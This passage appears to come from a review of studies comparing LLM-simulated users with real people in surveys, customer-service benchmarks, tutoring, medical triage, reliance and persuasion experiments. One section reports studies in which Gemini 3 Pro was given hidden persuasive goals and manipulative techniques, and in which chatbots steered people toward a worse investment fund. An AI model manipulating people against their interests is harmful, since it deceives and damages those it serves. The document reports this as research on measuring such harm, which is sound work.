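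A person's own consistency is not a true upper limit on how accurately their answers can be predicted. If someone answers yes to a question on 70% of days and no on the rest, roughly at random, two of their answers will agree with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A program that always predicts yes will be right 70% of the time, so its normalised accuracy will be 0.70 / 0.58, or 121%. Crude predictions can therefore score well when people answer inconsistently.

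The 85% and the 88% also come from different scoring rules. Park and colleagues counted exact matches on the survey, whereas Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers. Toubia's twins were about 72% accurate before the division, but they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects in the human data. This can happen because a twin may be close to the right answer in both conditions of an experiment and still miss the small difference between them.

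Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested the same twins much more thoroughly, running 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on 1,784 of the original participants. Many of the questions were new, which made it less likely that the language model had seen the results. Accuracy is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. For example, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

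| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the full twins and those with only demographic facts. The full twins did better on correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. But their correlation of 0.197 is still low, and such twins would be a poor way to identify the few patients whom a chatbot is most likely to mislead. The twins' average answers differed from the human averages by 0.352 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten people would give about as good an estimate of an average.

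They also found that the twins were more rational than their human counterparts. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release on the published study, adds that the twins were more optimistic about technology than their counterparts and more accurate for people with high education and income. These errors could all matter for the symptom chatbot. A twin that trusts technology more than the real patient does may follow advice that the patient would ignore, and the patients the twins represent worst may be among those with the least access to other advice.

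Models given demographic prompts predicted survey answers no better than simple statistical methods. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on the General Social Survey and on World Values Survey data from 63 countries. It compared them with a lookup table that predicts a person's answer from the most common answer among other respondents with similar demographics. On the American questions, the best model and the table both got 58.9% right, while logistic regression got 62.2%. On the international questions, the table got 38.8% right and the models got between 17% and 28%. Giving partial credit for near misses didn't change the result.

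Those models are no longer the strongest available, but Park and colleagues' results with Claude Opus 5.5 are consistent with theirs. Given only demographic information, it matched 60.4% of the survey answers, barely better than always choosing the most common one. The interviews did help, which seems to conflict with the small gains in Peng and colleagues' study. The newer model and different scoring may explain some of the gap, and the questions probably matter too. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that substantially repeated the interview, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring about four in ten more. When participants played economic games for real money, the interviews and surveys didn't improve the predictions, which were no closer than guessing the average choice. Personal information seems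 most useful when the person has already talked about something close to the question.

### Flattened groups and exaggerated differences

Simulated answers can be close to the human average and still vary too little. In Park and colleagues' demographic simulations, the standard deviation of survey answers was only 70% of that for human answers. This reduced variation is easy to miss in a summary, but it leaves out the unusual people who often matter most in a safety evaluation. If most patients act sensibly on a chatbot's advice and a few take it to mean they can ignore chest pain, a simulation of only typical patients will miss the harm.

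Some researchers have worried that simulations also flatten the differences between groups. Chen and colleagues found the opposite for attitudes linked to identity. They measured how much of the variation in answers a trait such as political views accounts for:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

Political views predicted the models' answers much more strongly than they did real Americans' answers. They explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models.

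A simulator can exaggerate the differences between groups in this way even if it gets every group's average right, because it can make the members of each group too much alike. Suppose two equally large groups have average answers of 4 and 5 on some scale, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. The variance between groups is 0.25 and the variance within them is 4, so η² is 0.25 / 4.25, or 6%. If the simulator keeps both averages but shrinks the standard deviation within each group to 0.5, the variance within groups also becomes 0.25 and η² rises to 50%. If the answers in each group follow a bell curve, about 40% of one group and 60% of the other really answer above 4.5, compared with 16% and 84% in the simulation, so the gap grows from 20 points to 68.

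Totals for the whole population can hide all of this. Chen and colleagues found that the models reproduced the overall distribution of American answers almost exactly when asked to give a probability for each option. The models did noticeably worse when they had to give a single answer as one person, as a simulated user must in every message of a conversation.

More information about each person reduces these distortions. Using interviews and surveys raised the standard deviation of Park and colleagues' simulations from 70% to 87% of the human value. It also lowered the average correlation between a simulated person's ideology and their other attitudes from 0.57 to 0.38, compared with 0.26 among the participants. Fine-tuning a smaller model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions helped further, but none of the methods made the simulated people less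 rational in the economic games. A more capable model isn't necessarily a better choice. The older GPT-4o, given only demographic information, showed little of the loss of variation that Park and colleagues found with Claude Opus 5.5.

Chen and colleagues also worked out how these errors would affect a team that used simulated respondents to find the group with the most extreme attitudes. The models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large and picked the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. On the international questions, they also produced large gaps where people showed almost none, in up to 41% of cases. A safety team that used demographic personas to identify which patients most needed a warning could easily warn the wrong ones.

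## How well simulated users reproduce conversations with AI assistants

In a conversation, unlike in a survey, users decide what to mention, when to object and when to give up, and the assistant's replies depend on those decisions. Small differences between simulated and real users can therefore lead to quite different conversations. Researchers have tested how much this matters by giving real and simulated users the same tasks with the same assistants and comparing the results.

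### The same shop with human customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people, keeping GPT-4o as the shop's agent throughout. They first measured how much simulators differ by running all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four models as the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who upgraded the simulator between two tests of the same agent could mistake that nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent. The team could not tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was a more capable customer or had seen the benchmark's public tasks in training.

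The human study used only 18 of the tasks. To choose them, the team ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, sorted the tasks into six difficulty bands by the number of successes, from none to five, and took three from each band. Each participant played the customer in four tasks. The team recruited nine groups of participants, nearly all of about 40 people. Six groups were in the United States, divided by age and dialect, and the other three were 18- to 34-year-olds, with one group each in India, Kenya and Nigeria. People and simulated customers worked from the same instructions, and the same program scored both.

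To compare the two, the team adapted a measure that statisticians use to check whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right:

calibration error = Σᵢ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people in band i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations that fall in that band. In the hardest band, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers, but it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with Americans. Each band holds about a sixth of the conversations, so this gap adds about 5.1 points to the error. In the fourth band, the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers and 39.0% with people, which adds 3.5 points. The total error for American participants was 15.1 points.

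Comparing only the overall averages would have hidden most of this error. The agent succeeded in 50% of the simulated conversations and 45.2% of those with Americans. These averages are close because the simulation underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on others.

Some of the 15.1 points probably come from how the team built the bands. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 30%, it has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the hardest band. People would then appear to do better than simulated customers even if both behaved identically. Chance also inflates the measure because the formula counts only the size of each gap, so random errors can't cancel out.

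Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customers in 165 retail and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They set each task's difficulty by the agent's average success across all their simulators. The calibration error between groups of human participants was 8.1 points, which gives a baseline for judging the simulators. GPT-4o's error as a simulator was 9.6 points, and GPT-5.1's was 17.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in 77.8% of conversations with the most favourable one.

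A simulator can reproduce an agent's success rate without behaving like a person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as between groups of people, but it scored only 60.3 out of 100 on Zhou and colleagues' overall measure of resemblance. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and people compared with other people scored 92.7. Faults that make the agent's job easier can offset faults that make it harder, but they may not do so with a different agent.

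Simulated and human conversations also fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones, and the user alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. Real customers misunderstood things, expressed themselves ambiguously or did only part of what their instructions asked. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would focus on the agent's mistakes in carrying out requests and might never learn how badly it handles confused customers.

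The people in both studies were also playing customers. They had not bought the keyboard or booked the flight, and someone with real money at stake might read more carefully or lose patience sooner. The comparisons measure how closely a language model matches a person playing the same customer, which may differ from how closely it matches an actual customer.

### Dialect, age and country

The American participants in *Lost in Simulation* were White people who said they mostly spoke Standard American English and Black people who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent performed worse for the second group, and the simulation predicted that group's results less accurately.

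| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, all | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
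| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The study compared every group with the same simulated conversations. Their 50% success rate happens to be very close to the rate for speakers of Standard American English, but it is more than ten points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between the two dialect groups remained statistically significant after the team adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, with success rates of 52.1% for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, although the team could recruit only 22 of the latter in that age group. The dialect groups also differed in race, so it's unclear from this study how much of the gap comes from the way people wrote.

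The evidence on countries is weaker. None of the differences in success between countries was statistically significant, and the samples are too small to rank the calibration errors. Forty people each did four tasks, which gives about 27 conversations per band. With so few, even a perfect simulator would have an average gap of seven or eight points by chance, so the difference between Kenya's calibration error of 15.6 and India's 18.9 may be noise.

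Seshadri and colleagues tried to reduce GPT-4o's calibration error by telling it whom it was playing, giving it a local first name and a home in Mumbai, Nairobi or Lagos. The error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians. They also asked the simulator to be less polite, since 39.2% of its messages contained "please", "thank you" or a similar phrase, about twice the human rate. This reduced the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English.

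Zhou and colleagues tested a more elaborate prompt on 50 tasks, telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and get frustrated after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for human users. But expressions of uncertainty rose to 13%, about twice the human rate, and the calibration error rose from 18 points to 29. Correcting a simulator's most visible flaw evidently doesn't make its results more accurate, so each new prompt needs its own comparison with human users.

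### Agreement with human ratings

*SimulatorArena* reports more favourable results. Dou, Galley and colleagues collected 909 conversations between 107 crowd workers and nine AI assistants, ranging from GPT-4o to the small Llama 3.1 8B. The workers chose a maths problem to get help with or a document to write, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played each worker in a new conversation with the same assistant, and a separate copy of GPT-4o rated that conversation.

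The team averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each combination of an assistant with one of three difficulty levels or three document types. It then measured agreement between simulated and human ratings by rank correlation, which compares only how the two sets of ratings order the groups. With detailed profiles of the workers, the correlation was 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for documents. Without profiles, it was 0.61 and 0.55. A simulated conversation with a profile cost about ten cents, while a human one cost more than five dollars.

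How impressive these correlations are depends on what the evaluator wants to know, because they change a great deal with the level of averaging.

| Ratings compared | Tutoring | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Individual conversations | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.88 | 0.37 |

Averaging removes the quirks of individual conversations, so the correlation should rise down the table, as it does for tutoring. For documents it falls to 0.37 because people rated seven of the nine assistants almost equally, between 8.45 and 8.82, so small errors changed their order. An ordinary correlation, which accounts for the size of the differences, was 0.93. The simulation was useful for identifying the two Phi-3 models people liked least, but it was little help in choosing among the other seven.

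The figures of 0.77 and 0.70 are probably somewhat optimistic. The team tried ten ways of prompting the simulator, chose the best for each task, and reported its result on the same data used to choose it. Each profile also came from the conversation the simulator was supposed to reproduce.

### Success rates and ratings measure different things

Seshadri and colleagues call simulated users "unreliable proxies", while Dou and colleagues call them a "practical, scalable alternative" to human evaluation. Their results are compatible because they tested different things. Seshadri and colleagues checked whether the simulated success rate was right for one agent, while Dou and colleagues checked whether simulated ratings put nine assistants in the right order. A simulator could rank the assistants perfectly and still make every one look ten points better than it was. A study with a single agent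 cannot show whether simulated users would rank several agents correctly.

Task success and user satisfaction also often differ. In the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the cases that τ-bench scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the cases it scored as successes. A simulator could therefore match people's ratings well and τ-bench's scores badly, or the reverse. Simulated ratings also tend to be too high. GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the conversations were higher than people's by 18% of the rating scale, and its ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher by 55%.

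*SimulatorArena* compared whether simulated and real students reached the right answer after tutoring, and agreement was modest. The GPT-4o simulator scored 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.5. No simulator could have scored 1, because in 35.3% of cases where two people worked on the same problem with the same assistant, only one got the right answer.

*EIBench* (2026) tests how well models manage a user's emotions in conversation. Its ranking of models had a rank correlation with human preferences of 0.82 when Qwen3-Max played the user and 0.70 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. Each simulator was biased towards its own model. Two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6, ranked several places lower with people than with the simulators. An evaluator could use such a ranking to shortlist models, but would need people to pick the best one.

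### Predicting a group's preferences and a person's

A simulation can predict which assistant is most popular without being able to predict which one a particular person would choose. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of prediction with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots for an earlier study. Each person talked with four versions of a Llama model, without knowing which was which, and ranked them: the standard model, one given a prompt about the user, one trained further on many people's preferences, and one trained further on that user's own preferences. People preferred the two versions with further training.

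GPT-4o then stood in for each participant, based on their demographic details, a statement of their values and their description of how an AI should behave. In one condition, it read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it talked to the four models itself about the same broad subject, then ranked them. The second condition is closer to how a company would test a new chatbot, because there would be no human transcripts to read.

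| | Judging human transcripts | Holding its own conversations | Participants' own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the models' overall popularity | 0.99 | 0.98 | |
| Chose the participant's favourite | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |
| Kendall's τ | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

Guessing would identify the favourite 25% of the time. To measure people's own consistency, Kirk and colleagues compared each participant's ranking with the separate scores they gave the same four conversations. Kendall's τ compares two complete rankings. Four models form six pairs, and

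τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

A value of 0.11 means that GPT-4o put about 56% of the pairs in the participant's order, when guessing would get 50% right.

The simulation predicted overall popularity so well because a slight tendency in the right direction becomes clear over 1,855 rankings. A correlation close to 1 is also easier to achieve with only four models. When GPT-4o judged the human transcripts, it reversed the order of the two most popular models, which people had ranked almost equally. Some of the agreement may arise because people and simulated users both favor long answers. The models with further training wrote longer replies, and people and simulated users were about equally likely to choose longer conversations. A simulator with that preference could predict the most popular model without any insight into the participants.

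GPT-4o's choices also depended heavily on the order in which it saw the models. After holding its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%, while people ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so this bias averaged out in the overall ranking, but it would distort a comparison that always listed the same model first.

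The conversations differed even more than the rankings. When asked to discuss something controversial or important to them, simulated users tended to choose evergreen topics such as universal basic income and remote work. Only people raised some topics, including abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict and events after GPT-4o's training cutoff. People's conversations varied most when the subject was emotional wellbeing, but simulated users' conversations on it were still very similar to each other, which is worrying for the mental-health tests that use simulated users.

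Simulated users also failed to reproduce how flattery builds up. Kirk and colleagues had a model score every message for sycophancy from 1 to 10, and tested whether the score of one side's message predicted the score of the other's next message. With people, each additional point in the user's message predicted a rise of 0.15 in the assistant's reply, and the assistant's sycophancy also predicted more from the user. Simulated users were much more sycophantic than people from their first response onwards, averaging 3.41 against 1.18, but each additional point in their messages predicted a fall of 0.08 in the assistant's reply. A test with these simulated users could miss a chatbot that gradually draws people into mutual flattery, even though the simulated conversations contain more flattery overall.

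A much smaller experiment shows that simulating users can reverse a practical conclusion. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested two methods that learn a user's preferred style from the changes they make to article summaries. When GPT-4o played the users, both methods beat a system that learned nothing after just one edited summary. With 30 people, one method showed no significant improvement over time. The other improved, but Gröner and Chiou distrust that result because the participants in that group seemed tired and mostly deleted sentences. They conclude that neither method was worth the extra computation.

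The simulated users made the task too easy by editing more thoroughly and consistently than people do. But the human result is fragile because each method had only 8 to 13 participants, and Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 people for leaving the first summary unchanged. Some of them may have been careless, but others may have behaved as many real users would.

### Results with newer simulators

Most of these findings come from studies that used GPT-4o to simulate users. It played the users in PRISM-X, the writing experiment and the human comparison in *Lost in Simulation*, and most of the users in SimulatorArena. Nobody seems to have repeated the dialect comparison with a current simulator. Researchers have tested newer models on other aspects of conversation, with mixed results.

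Newer general-purpose models still don't write like users. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) used three classifiers to distinguish human messages from generated ones. A conversation passed if at least one classifier labeled it human. Only 10.2% of conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol as the user passed. The team then trained its own simulator, UserLM-2.0, from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They first trained it on real users' messages, then rewarded it both for conveying what the task required and for writing messages that a classifier labeled human. They kept retraining the classifier so that the simulator couldn't rely on exploiting a single weakness in it.

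UserLM-2.0 passed 71.8% of the time, and 46.2% of its conversations were both natural and faithful to the task, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. These results are much more encouraging than the earlier ones from fine-tuning, although two of the three classifiers closely resemble the one UserLM-2.0 was trained to fool. Specialised training also seems to help with ratings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that trained simulators' ratings on SimulatorArena's conversations correlated better with human ratings than prompted models' ratings did at every model size tested.

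A simulated user has to react to the same things a real user would, as well as sound natural. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) chose Claude Sonnet 5 as its simulated user after five experts rated the realism of six candidates. Experts can notice stilted wording in a transcript, but one conversation doesn't show them whether the simulated user would have responded differently to a different reply.

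*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested that directly with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Unlike the paid participants in the τ-bench studies, these users came with their own requests. Huang selected about 1,800 conversations in which the assistant had just challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had simulators write the user's next message. A model then judged whether the real and simulated users pushed back.

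| User | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

The figures for the Claude models come from only 200 conversations, so their exact order means little. Still, in the table, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 pushed back too often but responded to disagreement roughly as people do. GPT-6 Luna pushed back equally often whether the assistant agreed or disagreed. However, in 21.2% of its replies to a challenge, it claimed that the assistant had misunderstood the request. If all of those replies counted as pushback, the difference between its two pushback rates would be at least as large as the human difference. Huang judged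 that about half of them should count, which would still leave the difference smaller than the human one, but by less.

When GPT-6 Luna played the user, its behavior depended most on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it pushed back 21.1% of the time if a model judged the assistant's position to be correct and 48.8% if not. Real users pushed back 19.3% and 23.8% of the time, respectively. GPT-6 Luna even objected when the assistant endorsed the user's own mistaken beliefs, apparently because it drew on knowledge that the user lacked. The symptom chatbot's simulated patients might likewise dispute dangerous advice that real patients would accept, which would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

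Huang instructed GPT-6 Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. The model then corrected the user's own mistaken beliefs less often, but it disputed incorrect challenges almost as often as before (52.0% of cases, down from 53.7%). Showing it real users' replies to similar messages brought its overall rate of pushback closer to the human rate but did not make it more sensitive to disagreement.

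## Simulated users where the outcome is harm to the person

A transcript can show that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but not whether anyone followed it. Many harms happen to the person, who may put off seeing a doctor, rely on a wrong answer, accept a misleading argument, become distressed, or come to depend on the chatbot. A simulated user can't suffer any of these harms, so an evaluator has to treat what it writes as a prediction about real people.

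### Harmful output and harm to a person

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of Gemini 3 Pro, measured the model's output and its effect on people separately. It defines "process harm" as an attempt to manipulate someone, whether or not it works, and "outcome harm" as a resulting change in beliefs or behaviour that is against the person's interests. The 10,101 participants, in the UK, the US and India, considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some discussed it with the model, which had a hidden goal such as winning support for the policy, and the rest read a set of cards. In some conversations, the researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt.

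In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it had those instructions, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Among participants who started out on the other side, about 49% switched after talking to the first version and 46% after talking to the second, compared with 31% of those who read the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief. In the health task, however, 55% switched their preferred supplement after talking to the first version and 41% after talking to the second. An evaluator who only counted manipulative replies could not have predicted which of these results to expect.

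Harm to a person is easiest to measure when one choice is clearly worse. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30.

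### Medical advice to the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same human study that the symptom chatbot's makers would like to avoid, then repeated it with simulated patients. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios about having new symptoms. Participants had to choose one of five services, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The team randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. It collected 600 responses from each group.

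GPT-4o played every patient in the simulation. Its prompt contained the scenario, a statement that it had no medical knowledge, and instructions not to invent symptoms and to use lay language. It consulted each of the three models ten times about each scenario, for a total of 300 conversations.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
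| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models. Fewer than 34.5% of the model users named one, so the control group's rate can't have been much above 48%. The simulated patients' rate was 60.7%. A company that compared its simulated patients with a human control group would therefore have concluded that the models help people recognise what is wrong with them, when people using the models in the trial did worse than the control group. It would also have found an improvement of about 14 points in choosing the right service, where the trial found no significant difference.

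Bean and colleagues read the human transcripts to find out why the models' medical knowledge didn't lead people to correct answers. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the person never added any more symptoms. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all the human conversations, but many people didn't include it in their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and people were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones.

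The simulated patients chose the right service about as often as the models did when the models were given the whole scenario. The simulated patients may have passed on everything that mattered, or GPT-4o may have used its own medical knowledge despite the instruction. The study doesn't separate these explanations, but either would make the simulated patient a poor substitute for someone who doesn't know which symptoms are important.

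The simulated patients also varied less than real ones. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all or none of them chose the right service. Two human participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Testing with ten nearly identical simulated patients is unlikely to reveal that a small change in wording can have this effect.

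A simulation with the wrong averages could still be useful if it identified the scenarios that people find hardest. To check this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line for each model:

human score on a scenario = a + b × simulated score on that scenario

For choosing the right service, b was 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. When one scenario's simulated score was ten points higher than another's, its human score was on average only two or three points higher. Part of the reason is that most simulated scores were 0% or 100%, which would keep b well below 1 even if the simulation had ranked the scenarios perfectly. That can't explain the results for naming conditions, where b was −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. There, the simulated scores had no apparent relationship with the human ones. With only ten scenarios per model, all these estimates have wide margins of error.

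The participants imagined their symptoms, and people with real chest pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. All the models are now old, and the simulation used a single short prompt. A simulator trained on real users' messages would probably leave out more information, which would correct one of the faults, but it would also have to misjudge the chatbot's suggestions as often as people do.

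### Relying on an AI system's answer

Researchers usually study reliance by having people make a decision, showing them advice and letting them revise it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. One is the share of people who switch to the AI system's answer, and the other is the weight of advice, which for numerical answers is

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

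Someone who first guesses 40, is advised 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A high weight helps if the advice is right and harms if it is wrong, so researchers have to measure the two cases separately to detect overreliance.

In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu tried to reproduce a simpler human experiment from Rel-A.I. (2025), by Kaitlyn Zhou, Jena Hwang and colleagues. Fifty people saw questions with only the opening words of an AI agent's answer, and decided whether to use the hidden answer or look it up themselves. The questions covered college mathematics, abstract algebra, philosophy, world religion and law. The openings expressed strong ("I'm certain it's"), moderate ("I think it's") or weak certainty ("I'm not sure it's"). The five subjects and three levels of certainty gave 15 reliance rates to reproduce.

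Wang and Hu first asked four small open models to reply "rely" or "look up", repeating the experiment 48 times for each model. They then gave four models, three of them larger, a choice between A and B, and calculated the probability that each model assigned to relying on the answer. They asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. The table shows reliance rates for selected models, averaged over the five subjects. The figures for Phi 3.5 mini come from the first method and the others from the second.

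| Certainty of the opening | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B | Phi 3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 86.7% | 42.9% | 35.1% | 93.4% |
| Moderate | 54.3% | 33.2% | 22.4% | 93.3% |
| Weak | 9.4% | 11.1% | 0.3% | 77.0% |

Mistral Small came closest to the human rates under the second method, with an average error of 22.5 points. Like the humans, it relied more on confident answers, and its 15 rates had a rank correlation of 0.84 with theirs. But its average error was only 2.5 points when the agent was unsure and 43.7 points when the agent sounded certain, which is the case that matters most for safety. An evaluator using it to measure how much people rely on confident mistakes would have underestimated that reliance by half.

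The team also tested whether the models could predict in which subjects people rely more on AI. With three levels of certainty and ten pairs of subjects, there are 30 differences to predict:

error = average of |(proxy rate in subject a − proxy rate in subject b) − (human rate in a − human rate in b)|

For example, when answers were given with strong certainty, people relied on mathematics answers 1.0 point more often than on philosophy answers. Mistral Small relied on them 9.4 points less often, an error of 10.4 points. Its average error over all 30 differences was 8.3 points, the lowest of the four models. Assuming that the subject makes no difference gives an average error of 4.6 points, so even the most accurate model did worse than using no information about the subjects.

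A second sample of 50 people would have an expected error of 3.5 points. Wang and Hu had no second human sample, so they calculated this by generating artificial samples from the published rates, assuming that every decision was independent. The figure is close to 4.6 because the human differences are so small that only eight of the 30 stand out clearly from chance. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether a model can find real differences between subjects, although it showed that Mistral Small produced large differences that people didn't have. Qwen 7B got the direction right for seven of the eight clear differences, but all eight compare mathematics or algebra with a humanities subject, so a model could do well just by trusting mathematical answers more.

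When the prompts added personas that varied in how much they knew about trivia, how often they checked answers and how much they used chatbots, Phi 3.5 mini's error on the rates fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but its error on the differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2. Wang and Hu also changed the agent's stated speciality while keeping each question the same. Mistral Small relied on confident answers 13.3 points more often when the speciality matched the question. That seems sensible, but there are no human results for the same comparison.

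These failures don't rule out a better proxy. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and ran in a compressed form, and the team tested no leading commercial model. The original study hadn't released its participants' individual choices or a record of which opening went with which question, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the pairings and couldn't calculate how strongly one person's decisions were correlated. The task also leaves out whether the hidden answer was correct, so it measures reliance in general and can't distinguish justified trust from overreliance.

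### The same advice for different people

Advice that is safe for most people may be dangerous for a few. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get in shape for a big event. A moderate calorie deficit is reasonable advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner but not for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

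GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions about health and money. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular one. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice had written the user profiles. For the most vulnerable users, the average rating fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For the least vulnerable, it stayed about the same or rose.

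In real use, people might tell the chatbot about their circumstances and get safer advice. Kempermann and colleagues therefore added one, three or five personal facts to each question, in the order users said they would probably mention them. With five facts, the rating for the most vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about one point below the rating for a generic user. Ordering the facts by their importance for safety made no significant difference, mainly because the two orders were similar.

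The study shows that the safety rating a model gives depends on the information it has about the user. An evaluator who writes a detailed persona for a simulated patient should therefore also give it to the model that scores the conversation. But the study didn't simulate any conversations and used the profiles only to inform the judge, so it can't show whether a model playing a vulnerable person would behave like one. It also doesn't measure harm, because nobody acted on the advice. Experts didn't check o3's ratings, and a model given the profile of a poor, ill and isolated user might lower its score by more than a doctor or financial adviser would.

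### Persuasion

Simulated people come closest to real ones in persuasion experiments when the researcher already knows what each person believes. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), Pohl, Mehta and colleagues asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. They read three Reddit comments on each topic and then gave their views again. Six models simulated each participant, given their demographic details, personality, familiarity with the topic and initial view. For five of the six models, the simulated final views showed no significant bias in either direction.

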